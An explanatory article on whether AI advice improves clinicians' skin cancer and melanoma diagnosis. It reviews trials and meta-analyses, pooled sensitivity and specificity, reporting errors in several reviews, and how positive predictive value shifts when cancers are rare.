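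The study by Marchetti and colleagues (2023) included more melanomas, 95 among 603 lesions from 435 patients. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report that eleven dermatologists also used the algorithm, but that the only published measure of their performance was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the German study, dermatologists' AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.968. Patients are affected by how suspicious a lesion must look before the doctor removes it, which the AUC does not measure, so two doctors with the same AUC can remove very different numbers of moles.

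### New trials and unmeasured outcomes

Recent work has mostly tested the algorithms themselves or apps for patients. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a network on suspected melanomas in Australian primary care clinics. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) assessed the use of AI in the United Kingdom to reduce specialist appointments by identifying benign lesions among urgent cancer referrals. A trial of that use would need to follow the patients who did not see a specialist because of the AI, since any harm would occur among them.

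The largest recent randomized trial is the Dutch trial of the SkinVision app. When its leader, Marlies Wakkee, presented the first-year results in 2026, listeners asked whether such apps might work better if clinicians used them. She replied that clinicians would need more advanced technology, according to MDedge.

That technology now exists, at least for stored cases. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* reports an accuracy of 56.7% for an older convolutional network and 72.2% for a newer foundation model. All the clinical studies above used convolutional networks. Advice from a newer model might help residents and specialists more than a convolutional network's advice did in Seoul, but only a trial with patients can test this, because the contest winner's success on stored images poorly predicted its performance in the clinic.

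None of the trials described here has shown whether AI advice leads doctors to find melanomas at an earlier stage or prevents deaths. They also haven't measured how many cancers are later found in lesions that doctors left alone because of the AI, or whether doctors who have worked with AI for years become worse at diagnosing without it. They don't report how much scarring or worry patients avoid when a doctor cancels an excision.

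Size is the main obstacle to measuring advanced melanomas. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group. In the Dutch trial, about 0.3% of participants had a melanoma diagnosed within a year. If a quarter of those were advanced (0.075% of participants) and AI reduced that share by a third, to 0.05%, a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect the reduction. The Dutch researchers invited roughly 226,000 people and enrolled 19,009.

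Following people for ten years would reduce the number needed to about 16,000 per group if the yearly rates stayed the same. But the comparison group would have to go without the AI for the whole decade, and the comparison group in the Dutch trial received the app after one year.

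## What the pooled studies show

Most experiments with AI advice are too small to measure its effect precisely. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, which can reduce the uncertainty. But if the studies tested different things, their average may not describe any real situation well.

### How a meta-analysis combines two measures

Reviewers start with a table of counts for each study: cancers recognized, cancers missed, false alarms and harmless lesions correctly dismissed. More cautious readers tend to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity, so averaging the two measures separately would ignore the link between them.

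The bivariate random-effects model estimates both measures together. "Random effects" means that each study may have its own true sensitivity and specificity, which depend on its readers, images and algorithm. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Sensitivities of 60% and 90% have logits of 0.41 and 2.20. Their average, 1.30, corresponds to a sensitivity of 79%, slightly above the ordinary average of 75%. The model uses all the tables together to estimate the average logit for each measure, how much the studies vary around each average, and how strongly the two measures are correlated. Large studies get more weight, but their advantage shrinks when studies differ a lot, because even a very large study then covers only one situation out of many.

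Heterogeneity is the variation among study results that chance does not explain. It is the reason to report both a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average is known, and a prediction interval, which shows where a new study's result would probably fall. If studies are very heterogeneous, the confidence interval can be narrow while the prediction interval is wide.

### Ten studies of clinicians with AI

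Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten of the twelve studies they reviewed, because the other two did not provide the necessary counts. Sensitivity was 74.8% without AI (95% confidence interval 68.6% to 80.1%) and 81.1% with it (74.4% to 86.5%). Specificity was 81.5% without AI (73.9% to 87.3%) and 86.1% with it (79.2% to 90.9%).

| Group | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 10 | 74.8% to 81.1% | 81.5% to 86.1% |
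| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% to 86.5% | 79.2% to 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8% to 85.4% | 80.1% to 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 4 | 66.3% to 79.3% | 70.1% to 80.9% |
| Task: benign or malignant | 5 | 73.0% to 84.2% | 78.4% to 79.6% |
| Task: most likely diagnosis | 5 | 73.3% to 81.2% | 81.4% to 88.8% |

The "other" group includes general practitioners, nurse practitioners and medical students. All three experience groups improved significantly on both measures, and the least specialized group improved most.

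The overall figures in this table do not fit well with the subgroup figures. The two task groups together contain all ten studies, and their sensitivity rose by 11.2 and 7.9 points, yet overall sensitivity rose by only 6.3. Unaided specificity is also higher for all clinicians than for any of the three experience groups. This is probably because the overall figures come from two separate models, one with AI and one without, while the subgroup figures come from a different kind of analysis. Both approaches show a benefit from AI advice, but their estimates differ by several points.

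Krakowski and colleagues modeled the results with and without AI separately because their software could not handle paired data. Most of the studies had compared each reader with and without AI, and the overall analysis loses the advantage of that pairing. The overlap between the two overall confidence intervals therefore doesn't show that the improvement is due to chance.

Treating each reading as independent also makes the results look more precise than they are. If 60 physicians each judge 100 images, they produce 6,000 readings of only 100 lesions. When an image is misleading, many physicians will misread it, so those readings carry much less information than readings of 6,000 different lesions would.

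The published intervals also give a rough estimate of how much results vary between studies. If the ten studies counted equally and nearly all the uncertainty came from differences between them, a new study would probably find a sensitivity between 52% and 89% for unaided clinicians and between 54% and 94% for clinicians using AI. A hospital that introduces an AI tool therefore cannot assume its own doctors will reach the average of 81%. The wider range with AI fits Krakowski and colleagues' observation that sensitivity varied more among assisted clinicians, whose results also depend on algorithms of differing quality.

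### What went into the averages

Seven of the ten studies were reader studies and three were done in clinics. They include the Vienna comparison with 302 readers, Jain and colleagues' teledermatology cases and the two Korean studies of trainees. Cho and colleagues studied only the lips, asking 44 physicians and medical students to judge 40 photographs, half of them showing malignant lesions. Another study covered only moles and melanomas on the palms and soles.

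The AI advice varied as much as the lesions did. Some clinicians saw a malignancy score, some saw three or five possible diagnoses, and others saw a percentage for every disease. Developers also trained the algorithms on widely varying numbers of images. On average, AI advice tends to help in these studies, but readers can't use that average to choose an algorithm or advice format.

Krakowski and colleagues checked whether a few studies were responsible for the result. Leaving out the outliers raised both measures slightly, and leaving out the study with the weakest methods changed little. These checks don't address weaknesses that most of the studies share, such as the use of selected images.

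The meta-analysis also found no sign of publication bias, which arises when journals publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. The test looked for a relationship between a study's size and its measured accuracy, and with ten studies it would often miss one. It was also run separately on accuracy without AI and accuracy with AI. A test of the improvement itself would be better at detecting a more worrying possibility, that researchers did not publish experiments in which AI made no difference.

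### No clear change in specificity for benign-or-malignant decisions

In the five studies where clinicians only had to call a lesion benign or malignant, sensitivity rose by 11.2 points and specificity rose by 1.2 points, a change in specificity that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.892). In the five studies where clinicians named the most likely diagnosis, specificity rose by 7.4 points.

This may be because a named benign diagnosis gives clinicians a reason to stop worrying. A clinician who suspects melanoma and sees "benign keratosis, 85%" can check whether the lesion looks like a keratosis. A malignancy score of 15% gives them nothing to check, and readers in Vienna tended to treat even scores of about 25% as suspicious. Malignancy scores may raise clinicians' suspicion more easily than they lower it.

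But the evidence for a real difference between the tasks is weak. The confidence intervals for specificity in the benign-or-malignant group run from about 64% to 89% both with and without AI, so the pooled data are compatible with a sizeable improvement or decline. Results also vary between individual studies. According to Salinas and colleagues, specificity rose by 1.1 points in Han and colleagues' study of photographs, and from 76.4% to 85.0% when physicians received AI advice in the third session of Lee and colleagues' study of palms and soles. The two groups of studies also differed in their lesions, readers and algorithms, so the task may not be the cause. To isolate the effect of the task, an experiment would have to give the same readers both tasks with the same algorithm.

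### An algorithm's results mistaken for assisted doctors' results

In five studies from the meta-analysis by Salinas and colleagues, generalists had a sensitivity of 64.6% and a specificity of 72.8%, while AI had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 66.5%. AI's lower specificity seems at first to contradict the finding that non-dermatologists raise fewer false alarms with AI.

However, these figures compare algorithms working alone with generalists who received no advice. In their umbrella review (a review of other reviews), Sollis and colleagues wrongly present these differences, and the 2.1-point difference for expert dermatologists, as the effect of AI assistance. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* (2025), another umbrella review, correctly describes the overall results from Salinas and colleagues as a comparison of algorithms with clinicians.

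The mistake matters for primary care. As Sollis and colleagues present the figures, AI seems to cause about 22 needless referrals for each additional cancer found when 1% of lesions are cancers, but that would be the result of letting the algorithm decide instead of the generalist. Krakowski and colleagues' figures imply that generalists and other non-dermatologists who received AI advice would find about one more cancer and raise 107 fewer false alarms among 1,000 lesions, ten of them cancers.

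An advised generalist can reject some of the algorithm's false alarms, so the two comparisons need not agree. The algorithms in the five studies also used cutoffs that favoured sensitivity. Their likelihood ratios show that they separated cancers from benign lesions better than generalists did. The algorithms were 2.76 times as likely to flag a cancer as a benign lesion, against 2.37 times for generalists. They were 0.11 times as likely to clear a cancer as a benign lesion, against 0.48 times for generalists. With a stricter cutoff, the algorithms might therefore have matched the generalists' specificity and still found more cancers.

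The two meta-analyses also pooled different kinds of studies. Salinas and colleagues included only two-way decisions made from dermoscopic images, whereas much of the improvement in specificity in the other meta-analysis came from studies in which clinicians named a diagnosis. All five studies with generalists drew the algorithm's test and training images from the same collection, which tends to overstate how well an algorithm would perform elsewhere.

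Salinas and colleagues only counted results for assisted clinicians. Eleven of their 53 studies tested assistance. Nine of the eleven found an overall improvement, and generalists improved most in six of those nine. Such a count gives a small study as much weight as a large one and does not measure the size of the benefit.

### How reliable are the reviews?

In their umbrella review, Sollis and colleagues counted three reviews as evidence on assisted clinicians: the two meta-analyses above and one that reported a 15% improvement in accuracy for melanoma detection with total body photography. Since one of the three did not pool assisted readings, the umbrella review adds little to what Krakowski and colleagues had already found.

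Most of the assisted-reading studies used curated images in experimental settings instead of consecutive patients. Sollis and colleagues make this criticism of all of them, but three of the ten studies in Krakowski and colleagues' meta-analysis examined patients in clinics.

One overview of 37 reviews rated 22 at high risk of bias and only ten at low risk. Many of the reviews probably count the same evidence, since more than half include image sets from the ISIC archive. Agreement between reviews with overlapping studies is therefore not independent confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* rated 75% of the skin cancer evidence it assessed as low or very low quality.

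### Melanoma in prospective studies

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues included only prospective studies, in which researchers collected patients' dermoscopic images and diagnoses during the study instead of using stored images. Of the eleven studies they found, nine measured dermatologists' performance, five measured AI alone, and one provided usable figures for dermatologists with AI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
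|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| AI alone | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Dermatologists with AI, one study | 91.9% | 83.7% |

The last row is the German study by Winkler and colleagues, and the sensitivity it lists appears to be wrong. The study reported that dermatologists with AI recognized all 38 melanomas (100%), and Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026) give the same figure in *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues may have entered the balanced accuracy as the sensitivity, since the average of 100% and the 83.7% specificity is 91.85%. Their accuracy figure, 86.4%, also matches 38 recognized melanomas. Either way, the row describes 22 dermatologists and one algorithm and is not a pooled result.

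The comparison between dermatologists and AI alone is also fragile because Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues took simple averages instead of using a bivariate model, so a result based on 18 melanomas counted as much as one based on 140. The AI average combines ten results from five studies. The lowest sensitivity comes from the algorithm that won the 2018 ISIC contest, which recognized only 16.4% of melanomas in the clinic. Without that result, the average sensitivity of AI would be 88%.

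Four of the other nine results come from a single British study, which tested two versions of one product at two sites. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* lists their sensitivities as 95%, 97%, 100% and 100%. Without the British study, the average sensitivity for AI would fall from 80.9% to about 70%, below the dermatologists' 78.6%. Diao and colleagues did not include that study, and they concluded that AI had lower sensitivity than dermatologists using dermoscopy. The two reviews were published four months apart, and this one study may be enough to explain why they rank AI and dermatologists differently on sensitivity.

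Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in most studies because they enrolled only people with preselected lesions and because of how they defined a diagnosis. Nine studies assessed only whether a lesion was melanoma, although a dermatologist also has to recognize basal cell carcinomas and many harmless conditions. In one Canadian study, the researchers counted each decision to excise as a diagnosis of melanoma, so dermatologists who removed doubtful moles as a precaution had a specificity of only 29.3%. The pooled average combined that figure with results from studies that recorded diagnoses directly.

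### From pooled accuracy to a population with few cancers

Sensitivity and specificity do not tell a patient how likely a positive result is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of lesions that are cancers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

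Suppose clinicians examine 1,000 lesions, 20 of them cancers, with the overall sensitivity and specificity that Krakowski and colleagues report. Without AI, they find 74.8% of the 20 cancers, or about 15, and raise false alarms on 18.5% of the 980 harmless lesions, or about 181. About 15 of the 196 lesions they flag are therefore cancers, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. With AI, they find about 16 cancers and raise about 136 false alarms, so the positive predictive value is 10.6%.

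| Cancers among 1,000 lesions | Advice | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Without AI | 15 | 181 | 7.6% |
| 20 | With AI | 16 | 136 | 10.6% |
| 200 | Without AI | 150 | 148 | 50.3% |
| 200 | With AI | 162 | 111 | 59.3% |
| 500 | Without AI | 374 | 93 | 80.2% |
| 500 | With AI | 406 | 70 | 85.4% |

When half the lesions in a study are cancers, as in some reader studies, most positive diagnoses are correct, but at 2% prevalence about nine in ten are false positives, even with AI assistance.

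When half the lesions are cancers, AI advice mainly helps clinicians find more of them. When only 2% are, the main benefit is 45 fewer false alarms per 1,000 lesions, and clinicians find about one more cancer. The reduction in false alarms depends entirely on improved specificity, which is missing in studies where clinicians only decided between benign and malignant. With those studies' figures, false alarms would fall only from 212 to 200, and clinicians would find about two more cancers.

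A real deployment offers a rough check on such numbers. At one site in the British study, the newer version of the software assessed 2,585 lesions, 2.2% of them melanomas. According to *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, it flagged all 58 melanomas and 482 other lesions, a positive predictive value of 10.7%. These results are for the AI alone, and some of the 482 may have been other skin cancers that also needed treatment. But they show that when melanoma is this rare, software that misses none can still flag about eight other lesions for each melanoma it finds.

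### Why the accuracies may change with the population

The calculation for 1,000 lesions assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when cancers are rarer. They probably would not, because a population with few cancers contains more ordinary moles and sun spots that are easy to recognize. For this reason, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect studies of preselected lesions to underestimate specificity. They also expect such studies to overestimate sensitivity.

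The selection of lesions can affect measured accuracy more than AI does. A meta-analysis of studies from 1993 to 2006 found that dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% in the newer prospective studies. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the older studies, which often included more obvious melanomas and more obviously harmless lesions. Among 980 harmless lesions, the two specificities correspond to 88 and 242 false alarms. The difference of 154 is more than three times the 45 false alarms that AI prevented in the calculation.

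A doctor who already dismisses most harmless lesions has fewer false alarms for AI to prevent. At the rates Pham and colleagues cite, primary care physicians examining 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, would raise about 85 false alarms and miss ten melanomas. AI advice could help these physicians find some of the missed melanomas but could easily add false alarms. The non-dermatologists in Krakowski and colleagues' meta-analysis started from a specificity of 70.1%, so AI had many more false alarms to prevent.

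In a study with a broader mix of cases, reported by McNulty (2026), AI raised fewer false alarms than clinicians but missed more cancers. It correctly cleared 94% to 97% of benign lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which implies that it recognized only about 67% to 70% of the malignant ones. Following its advice would therefore risk false reassurance, whereas following the algorithms in Salinas and colleagues' comparison with generalists would mostly have added false alarms.

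People may also use the advice differently when cancers are rare. Most of the AI's alarms are correct in a reader study with many cancers, but a general practitioner working at 2% prevalence would see mostly false alarms and might begin to dismiss them. Physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment learned within ten cases to follow a less accurate aid less often. If general practitioners did the same with the AI's alarms, they would avoid some needless referrals but would also be more likely to dismiss a correct alarm.
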